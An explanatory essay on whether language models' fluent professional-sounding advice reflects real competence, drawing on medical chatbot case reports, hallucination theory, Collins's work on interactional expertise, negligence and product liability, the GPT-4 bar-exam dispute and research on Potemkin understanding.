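# Fluent Language-Model Answers, Professional Competence and Responsibility for Advice

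## What professional competence is and who is involved when a model gives advice

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text. Most people use one through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and many now ask it questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. The answers usually have *fluency*, meaning they are well formed, confident and in the language of the field, whether or not they are correct. *Competence* is the ability to do a profession's work to its accepted standard, reliably and in unfamiliar cases. Psychology and law matter as much as computer science in determining how far fluency is evidence of competence, and who is responsible when a reader mistakes one for the other.

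*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Monthly use has grown from about 17% of US adults to 29% in two years, according to the health-policy organisation KFF (2026). Of the health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it of little or no help. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people who could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one would often not have needed to ask.

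### A reassuring answer

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) includes part of one patient's chat log. The patient, a man in his sixties, had just undergone catheter ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring small areas of heart tissue. Within four days he had a spell of double vision. A specialist told him it was a harmless after-effect and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back.

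When the visual disturbance came back, he asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) whether this was possible after catheter ablation. ChatGPT said yes and listed medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes. It advised him to inform his physician, but added that in most cases such disturbances are temporary and improve on their own. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance, and the hospital eventually diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting deficit.

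Much of the reply was true, and it answered the question he typed, but it was dangerous because the causes it listed did not include a stroke. When Saenger and colleagues entered a version of the question that ended "Could this be a stroke?", ChatGPT's advice was to seek immediate medical attention. The patient had thought of a stroke but left the word out, hoping for a milder explanation that would spare him the trip. Afterwards he praised the chatbot's answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and called the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible.

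This case shows how a fluent answer can lead someone to treat a question as settled when it should have stayed open. It cannot show that chatbots are worse than physicians, because it is a single case with a model that developers have long since replaced, and a human specialist had made the same misjudgement. Both the specialist and the chatbot also told him to go back to a doctor.

Newer systems still make errors of this kind. In 2026 researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes 60 written scenarios, each run under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 exchanges. In some conditions, another person played down the symptoms. Three physicians determined the correct urgency of each case. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half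 of cases that required emergency care* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies and overrated that of roughly 65% of the non-urgent cases. In one scenario, it correctly described the danger of a patient's early signs of respiratory failure but still gave the wrong advice.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the numerical parameters of a network so that it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. The corpus can include medical textbooks, court opinions and forum posts, which is why the finished model can continue a text in almost any professional register. It generates an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token.

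Pretraining alone is enough to produce *fabrications*, false statements or invented sources that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this happens even when the corpus contains no errors. They start from the set of all plausible strings and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then use the model as a judge, which accepts any string to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the rest. On a test set made half of valid text and half of random errors, this judge will be mistaken at some rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors, err, then satisfies

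err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is small after ordinary pretraining. When both terms are small, a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones of some type will generate false ones at a rate at least about twice its rate of misjudgement. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on how many appear exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of the birthdays there do, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A natural inference for professional advice is that a model should be more reliable when stating a doctrine that every textbook repeats than when citing an obscure judgment.

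After pretraining, developers turn the network into an assistant through *post-training*. Human raters compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers also train on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. A program can seldom check advice about a patient or a lawsuit, so training for such advice depends more on the raters. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

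Scoring rules also reward guessing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer scored minus one, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They doubt that adding a few tests for fabrication would help much while the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

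Many chatbots can also search the web, open documents or run calculations while answering, and add the results to the text from which the model generates its reply. This helps most with the isolated facts that pretraining handles badly. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title and year in the form of a proper reference. A search would probably have found the correct title. Even with search, though, a model can retrieve a poor source or misreport a good one.

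Confident wording is not by itself a measure of accuracy. A model generates a phrase like "in most cases" by the same process as the rest of the sentence, and it need not separately estimate whether the claim is correct. Some evidence suggests that models could make such estimates. In its review of earlier work, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers roughly match how often those answers are right. A person reading a paragraph of advice does not see those probabilities. The same review cites a proof that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input, but the proof leaves open how rare the errors can become.

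### What a profession adds to knowledge

A doctor has read many of the same textbooks that go into a training corpus, but has also spent years practising under supervision, and much of what trainees learn from supervisors is never written down. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives as examples the skill of taking a patient's history and "clinical gestalt", the overall impression that a clinician forms from how a patient looks, sounds and behaves. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. A model may still master the language of the field without it, an ability that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise.

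Professionals also have a duty to ask and to examine. Laypeople often do not know which facts matter, so a competent adviser establishes them before advising. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models do this. It rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations, disclosed each patient's information in up to three steps, and fixed the right action at every step: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient to urgent care. Eleven models wrote free-form replies at 269 test steps. Their macro-F1 scores, which weight the four actions equally and have a maximum of 100, ranged from 31.2 to 50.4. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the scores ranged from 46.9 to 63.4. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies written under that instruction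 did so.

The exact percentage deserves some caution because an instruction to be action-oriented may itself discourage questions, and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both helped to write the cases and classified the replies. But the pattern is clear in an example that Hua and colleagues print. When a user reported only feeling dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down and drinking water, then gave a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, followed by the common causes. It ended with the questions that a clinician would have needed answered first.

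The remaining additions are institutional. A licence is the state's permission to practise, which a regulator grants after examinations and supervised work and can later withdraw. Doing reserved work without one is *unlicensed practice*. A lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice accuses OpenAI of this, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Disciplinary bodies can suspend a doctor or lawyer over a complaint, even if nobody has sued. Liability insurance, which many professionals must carry, covers claims that the individual could not pay. These institutions give a doctor reasons to be careful and give the patient a remedy and an identifiable person to claim against, but they don't guarantee that the doctor is right, as the case of the man with double vision shows. A model has no licence to lose and no assets, and because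 the law does not treat it as a person, any claim has to be made against a company or a human being.

### Who is involved, and by which route

The *developer* is the company that builds a model or an application on top of one, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. The *deployer* is the firm, hospital or professional that uses an AI system to serve others, such as a clinic that puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients. The *user* asks the question and acts on the answer, as the clinic's patient does. One party can hold two roles at once. A solicitor who asks a chatbot for precedents is its user, and is also a deployer because the solicitor is using it to serve a client.

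When a person gets advice directly from a general chatbot, no professional reads the answer first, and the only agreement is usually the developer's terms of use. This was the patient's situation, and it is common. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions each day.

Advice can also come through a company's chatbot. A bank, an airline or an insurer offers a model under its own name and supplies it with its own policies, so the customer has every reason to take the answer as the company's word. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* describes a court ruling that attributed a chatbot's responses to the company and rejected the idea that the chatbot was an independent third party.

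When a professional uses AI to prepare advice, a trained person whose licence is at stake has the chance to catch mistakes. The client may not know that the professional used AI. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them when AI plays a part in their care.

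### Negligence, standard of care and product liability

The parties to a contract often agree in advance who will bear a loss. Without a contract, the answer often depends on the law of negligence, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains. *Negligence* is a civil wrong for which a person or company must pay when their carelessness causes harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a loss the law will compensate.

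A claim in the double-vision case could depend heavily on causation. A court would ask whether the man would have gone to hospital but for ChatGPT's answer, and he had already heard from his specialist that the symptom was harmless and was looking for a reason to stay at home. His loss was a day's delay, without lasting injury. Lawyers also worry about proving causation more generally. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The taskforce thinks existing law can cope with most claims but, according to the Law Gazette, warns that "liability gaps" may appear where an autonomous system has made the decision.

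The *standard of care* is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of a profession. A doctor who falls below it is in breach of duty despite honest effort, but is not liable merely because a patient got worse. The standard can change as a profession's tools change. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* summarises the Taskforce's view that a professional may be liable for using AI carelessly and also for failing to use it where a competent colleague would have.

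*Product liability* holds the maker of a defective product responsible for the harm the defect causes. In its strict form, the injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, which is why Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* calls strict liability the more favourable theory for victims. A strict liability claim over the double-vision case would depend on whether ChatGPT 3.5 was a product and, if so, whether a reassuring paragraph that omitted stroke made it defective, regardless of how much care OpenAI had taken.

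## Whether speaking an expert's language shows expertise

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, since 1972. He went to nearly all their conferences from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build a detector, but he could talk physics with the specialists over dinner and make reasonable technical judgements. He had interactional expertise but lacked what he and Robert Evans call *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work and add to it.

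A model that writes like a cardiologist has some command of the language of cardiology. Its writing may also be evidence that it could do a cardiologist's work, but that depends on how much of the language a model can master without being able to do the work.

### Language without practice

Collins and Evans argue in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that a community needs both practice and talk to develop its understanding of the world, but that an individual can acquire this understanding from the talk alone. Someone who spent long enough among cyclists could learn to say everything that cyclists can say about riding, and still be unable to ride a bicycle. By "language" they mean knowing which objection matters and what to ask next, as well as vocabulary and grammar.

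They give an example from 2000, when Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the hundredfold increase in length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. A reader of popular science might well have conceded the point. Collins, who had never built a detector, found a real gap in the argument by asking whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light inside the instrument that the full-size detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he considered such noise a technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

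The *strong interactional hypothesis* takes this idea to its limit. It holds that, in principle, a person with only interactional expertise can become as fluent in a field's language as a full contributory expert, so that no test involving language alone could tell them apart. The consequence for examinations follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be the possibility that a candidate is a contributory expert, and I the possibility that the candidate is a purely interactional expert of the highest fluency. After a pass, the odds are

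P(C | pass) / P(I | pass) = [P(pass | C) / P(pass | I)] × [P(C) / P(I)]

If the hypothesis is true, the first ratio on the right equals 1 for every test conducted in language, so passing such a test doesn't change the odds. Harder questions don't help, because they lower both chances of passing equally. A failure is still informative, because Collins and Evans hold that contributory experts also have interactional expertise. A candidate who cannot talk about the field therefore probably cannot practise in it either.

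A test with written answers can test more than language. Asking someone to draft an indemnity clause tests their ability to do legal work, while asking how to draft one tests their ability to talk about it. The hypothesis therefore limits what a written test can show about surgery much more than what it can show about drafting contracts.

Collins and Evans offer the hypothesis as a bold conjecture. They say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on people who had been blind from an early age, and were surprised when they did not find the point at which it failed. They have since concluded that it needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because people may fail from too little exposure to the specialists' talk, or pass because they picked up some of the practice along the way.

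### Collins poses as a physicist

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the *imitation game*, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A member of one group pretends to belong to another, and members of that other group try to spot the pretender. In the first game about gravitational waves, a physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a specialist. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the real physicist.

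The rules made his task easier. Collins and Evans report that they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style. The result is good evidence that a person who cannot do physics can discuss it well enough to pass among physicists, but it is no evidence that he would have passed if the judges had asked for a calculation.

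In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. This time he compared his answers with those of three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
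|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their colleagues and well above scientists from neighbouring fields. The markers in the last column gave everyone nearly the same score, which led Collins to conclude that all experts look alike to the public. With only two such markers, this result is only suggestive. But a layperson reading a chatbot's answer is in the same position as those markers.

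When asked why a future detector should be underground, Collins said the main reason was the changing gravitational pull of moving air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. Collins was so sure of his answer that he marked the specialists down for theirs. Interactional expertise goes out of date without regular contact with practitioners, and a language model that relies on older text can make the same kind of error just as confidently.

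### What experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is the case. He argued that skill cannot consist entirely of knowing rules. A person can apply a rule well or badly, so if every skilled act required a further rule, no one could ever begin. A medical student may recite the steps for feeling an enlarged spleen and still miss one. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a related point in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line.

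Sometimes knowledge is tacit only because nobody has yet worked out what matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This shortened a connecting lead and so reduced its inductance, but a builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. The explanation was published later.

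Tacit knowledge covers some parts of medicine and law much more than others. Examining a body depends on touch and sight, so a model that receives only text gets a description after the skilled work is done. Reading a client means noticing hesitation, or a subject the client avoids. The man with double vision who left the word "stroke" out of his question to ChatGPT gave it no such sign. Sensing that a case is unusual comes from having seen many ordinary ones. A model is less obviously at a disadvantage here, since it can train on more case records than any doctor will read. Drug doses, filing deadlines and the elements of negligence are explicit knowledge, available in writing.

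Experts also know whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose standing had collapsed, published a paper claiming new support for his earlier detections. Collins asked around the field and found nobody else who had read it. In 2015 he and his colleagues submitted it to an automated screening system for physics preprints, and it passed easily. Collins and Thorne argue that specialists learn such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups, which models cannot join. A lawyer's sense of which arguments a particular judge will not tolerate is probably similar.

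Collins thinks that immersion in language can replace practice, and that a machine does not need a human body to be fluent. He doubts that models have full interactional expertise because they learn from the internet. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that this is a poor substitute for socialisation. A child learns from a family, and a scientist from a research group, that words have stable uses and that telling the truth matters. On the internet, a model is exposed to every opinion at once.

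A machine may be able to recover knowledge that experts cannot state. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, examples from real mathematics-tutoring conversations in which expert teachers had shown how they would respond to a child's mistake. The model wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then gave these steps to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, whose replies came closer to the experts' standard than those of novices given steps that experts had described in interviews.

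The finding weakens any argument that a model cannot learn a skill simply because experts cannot say how they do it. However, GPT-4o also graded the replies, although the researchers compared a sample of its grades with those of experienced tutors. The skill studied is also one whose results are already text. A hospital note, by contrast, records what a doctor concluded from pressing on an abdomen but very little of what the doctor felt.

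### The argument that models only simulate knowledge

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) go further than Collins. They argue that models do not form beliefs and only distinguish more likely continuations of a text from less likely ones. They identify seven differences between human and machine judgement, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, *metacognition* (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. They call it *epistemia* when plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

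In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a popular essay in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi asks the reader to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. He also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but he found that their explanations reflected patterns of wording, while the people's drew on facts, past events and experience. These explanations are limited evidence of how either group reached its ratings, because an explanation written afterwards, whether by a person or a model, need not describe how the judgement was made.

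Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, because the reader has still skipped the evaluation. But a patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis skips it too, and this is reasonable because someone competent did the evaluation and other people can check it. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make a related criticism in *Beyond Epistemia*. They accept the warning about fluent text but think it is unfair to compare a person who has training, colleagues and institutions with a model in isolation. A telescope does not perceive anything, yet astronomers gain knowledge with it because they have procedures for checking what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo would evaluate the whole practice of using a model, including who verifies its output and who is responsible for the result.

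In *Generative Chatbots AIn’t Experts*, the psychologists Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) make claims that are easier to test. They argue that human experts build advanced knowledge on simpler knowledge and can adapt it to new situations, whereas chatbots' knowledge is shallow and inflexible. They point out that ChatGPT could solve undergraduate mathematics problems but often failed at simple addition. When bots were shown a snow sculpture of feet and asked what would happen to the feet on a warm day, they often replied that the feet would sweat. In two thought experiments that they did not run, Cash and Oppenheimer also predicted that a chatbot would struggle with a version of chess in which the king moves two squares, and would probably not notice a dataset in which every participant had given the same answer.

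Part of this argument no longer applies to newer models. Systems that can run a calculation while answering now have little trouble with simple addition, and Cash and Oppenheimer expected chatbots to pass tests like the snow sculpture soon. Such examples can go out of date quickly, as happened with a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, as though the contestant could not see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly.

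Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people having discussed the glass doors online. In April 2025 they tried a new variant in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models said the contestant should switch, while all ten people who gave usable answers considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. The sample was small. The question also does not state what the contestant wants, so the models' answer is more literal than wrong. Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it. This makes their theory difficult to refute with puzzles, because they can attribute a failure to missing text and a later success to text that has since appeared.

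Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models entirely lack metacognition, the ability to monitor their own thinking, but a study by Cash and Oppenheimer suggests the lack is only partial. When chatbots predicted football results and award winners, their confidence matched their accuracy at least as well as people's did. In the drawing game Pictionary, people judged their performance more accurately after playing than before, while ChatGPT and Gemini judged theirs less accurately. So the chatbots could estimate how uncertain an outcome was but seemed to learn little from their own attempts. Cash and Oppenheimer thought that models might soon begin to monitor themselves without prompting. Since then, developers have made it routine for models to work through a problem, and often correct themselves, before answering.

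Models are still weak at acting on uncertainty. In the CARE-BENCH tests of 2026, they seldom asked for more information when they should have. Collins, Thorne and two colleagues call the tendency to answer without a reliable basis a "response imperative", according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026). They trace it to models' lack of a human upbringing and education. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to scoring rules that reward guessing. Their explanation is more hopeful, because developers can change those rules.

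### Competence as what a system can do

The main reply to all these arguments is that a model is competent if it does a profession's work to the accepted standard, reliably and in unfamiliar cases, whatever process produces the work. Patients judge surgeons by their results, without needing a theory of how surgeons' brains work. On this view, Quattrociocchi's doctor who has only read about bodies is alarming because we expect such a doctor to make mistakes. If careful trials showed that this doctor's patients did better than other doctors' patients, it would be odd to prefer the other doctors.

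Some researchers also doubt that understanding and pattern matching differ as sharply as the critics suppose. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reviews research on human and artificial cognition and concludes that both seem to rely on statistical processing, association and approximation. This means that critics cannot rule out understanding in models simply by calling the process statistical, though it does not show that models understand what they write.

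Another reply is that models no longer learn only from text, because in post-training they also attempt tasks that a program can check. A model trained this way has failed and changed in response, which is closer to practice than to reading about practice. The extreme case is game-playing programs, which Collins notes can become better than any human at chess within a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves. Such a program can play chess but cannot discuss it, whereas Collins could discuss the physicists' work without being able to do it. The reply is weaker for medicine and law, where a program can seldom check the work.

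Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the claim that models merely imitate experts. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A valid proof is correct regardless of its author's experience, and a new one adds to the field, which is what contributory expertise means. Collins and Thorne wrote that models fail when people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. That is no longer true in general. They allowed that computers might contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the procedures and progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but finding one that they had failed to find for decades is hardly routine.

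It is less clear how much of this applies to professional advice. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it. A diagnosis cannot be checked this way, and it can be wrong because of a fact the patient never mentioned. The proofs show that a system can do expert work without an expert's life experience, but patients cannot use them to judge whether the answer they are given is right.

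### Understanding, performance and responsibility

The word "expertise" tends to combine several questions, including whether a model understands what it writes and whether it can do a profession's work. The first question is about the model's internal workings. The quality of its answers does not settle it, because critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models understand even when they are right. People can investigate the second question by giving the model the work and comparing the results with the profession's standard. The strong interactional hypothesis is a reason not to accept good conversation about the work as a substitute for that test.

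Better performance does not enable a model to answer for what it does, which would mean explaining a decision to the person it harmed, facing discipline and paying compensation. Cabitza and Colombo hold the people and institutions around the model responsible, and would do so however well it wrote. Performance may matter most to someone choosing where to seek advice, but a person already injured by bad advice needs to find somebody who can be held to account.

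## What a passed exam shows about a model

A licensing exam has a few hundred questions, and the regulator then allows those who pass to handle thousands of situations that no question covered. This works because, in people, the untested abilities tend to come with the tested ones. Someone who can choose the right treatment for two hundred patients on paper has almost always spent years studying and training, and has also learned much of what the exam left out during those years.

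Researchers have checked this inference for doctors, with mixed results. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor marks in two British postgraduate exams to later sanctions. It also describes a 2014 study of international medical graduates in the US, which found higher mortality a decade later among patients of doctors with lower licensing scores. But *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a review that found minimal correlation between licensing scores and supervisors' ratings. Exam scores could never explain much of the variation in patient mortality, because individual physicians account for little of it. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to physicians and 12% to hospitals.

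*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. It depends on who takes the test as well as the questions. A spell-checker would get full marks in a school spelling test, but nobody would conclude that it could write a letter. All the evidence about doctors' exams concerns people, so judging a model by the same exam requires new evidence.

Benchmark developers often offer no evidence of construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any such evidence, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In medicine, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compared popular benchmarks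 with real clinical data and reported significant gaps, though it presents these experiments as a proof of concept.

One reason for such gaps is that exam questions supply the relevant facts, which a doctor would normally have to gather. Real patients leave facts out, and in the CARE-BENCH tests models seldom asked for them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites another test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when histories were complete, and in only 13.8% when four-fifths of the information was missing. In an Oxford experiment, high scores on written cases did not predict how well models did with real users.

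### The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam

The best-known exam result for a model is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. In 2023 the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito reported a score of 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. That was above even Arizona's demanding pass mark of 273. The percentile, reported as near the 90th, became the famous figure, but Martínez (2024) argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that it was too high.

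The estimate relied on results from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, so they score lower than candidates in general. Tech Brew (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays when compared with a recent July group. Martínez put it at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays among first-time candidates, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing (2024). Katz and Bommarito's team rejected the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

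Everyone in this dispute accepted that GPT-4, a model long since replaced, had passed. They disagreed about which people to compare it with. Its essay scores, which were roughly average or below, are more telling than its multiple-choice scores, because writing an argument is closer to a lawyer's work than choosing among printed answers. But even an undisputed score at the 90th percentile would not have shown that GPT-4 could do the work of a lawyer at the 90th percentile, because researchers had studied the link between scores and legal work only in people.

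### Keystone questions and Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formally states what examiners assume about candidates. It starts from the observation that people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can therefore pick a handful of questions that expose them all.

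Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the others. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might hold, including f\* and all the human misreadings. A *keystone set* S is then a minimal set of strings such that

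if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets every keystone question right must have understood the concept.

Suppose a court rule requires a party to appeal within 30 days of a judgment, not counting the day of the judgment. Suppose also that people misread this rule in only two ways, either by counting the day of the judgment or by counting only working days. The court gave judgment on 1 March.

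| Date of appeal | Correct reading | Misreading: count the day of judgment | Misreading: count only working days | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | In time | Late | In time | In time |
| 1 April | Late | Late | In time | Late |
| 10 March | In time | In time | In time | Late |

The first two dates form a keystone set. A question about 31 March catches only people who count the day of judgment, and a question about 1 April catches only those who count working days. The model in the last column answers both correctly, so an examiner would pass it. Yet it rejects an appeal made nine days after the judgment, even though such an appeal is in time under every human reading.

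Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that were all façade. A model has it when f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f\*. If F_l is the set of interpretations that a model might hold, the exam is a valid test of models when F_l = F_h, though it is enough for F_l to lie within F_h, meaning that models have no misreadings of their own. Without this assumption, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way. The assumption is needed to infer from that score how the model will do on anything else.

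The theory idealises human exams. A keystone set rules out only the mistakes on the examiner's list. In the example, a student who thought the deadline was the end of the calendar month would also answer both questions correctly, but would get the deadline wrong for a judgment given on 20 March. Students do pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems, so the practical issue is how much more often models can state a rule without being able to apply it.

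### How often models could define a concept but not use it

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the answer that would show understanding in a person. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 224 definitions, and 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether something was an example, writing an example that met certain constraints, and editing a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

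The *Potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.40 for both writing and editing. When judging examples, the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which the researchers doubled to a rate of 0.55 so that pure guessing would score 1. GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

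Mancoridis and colleagues print failures that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. This is persuasive for those examples, but the study gives no comparable failure rate for people. They also considered the objection that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. Requiring several correct judgements as well improved the results only modestly. However, their criterion was strict, since a model had to answer ten further questions correctly, and one that was right 90% of the time on each would do so in only about 35% of attempts.

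In a second experiment, each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example and later judged which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, scored 0.04. R1 rarely contradicted itself, but its Potemkin rate was still 0.47 for judging examples and 0.52 for editing, so its mistakes were more consistent without being much rarer.

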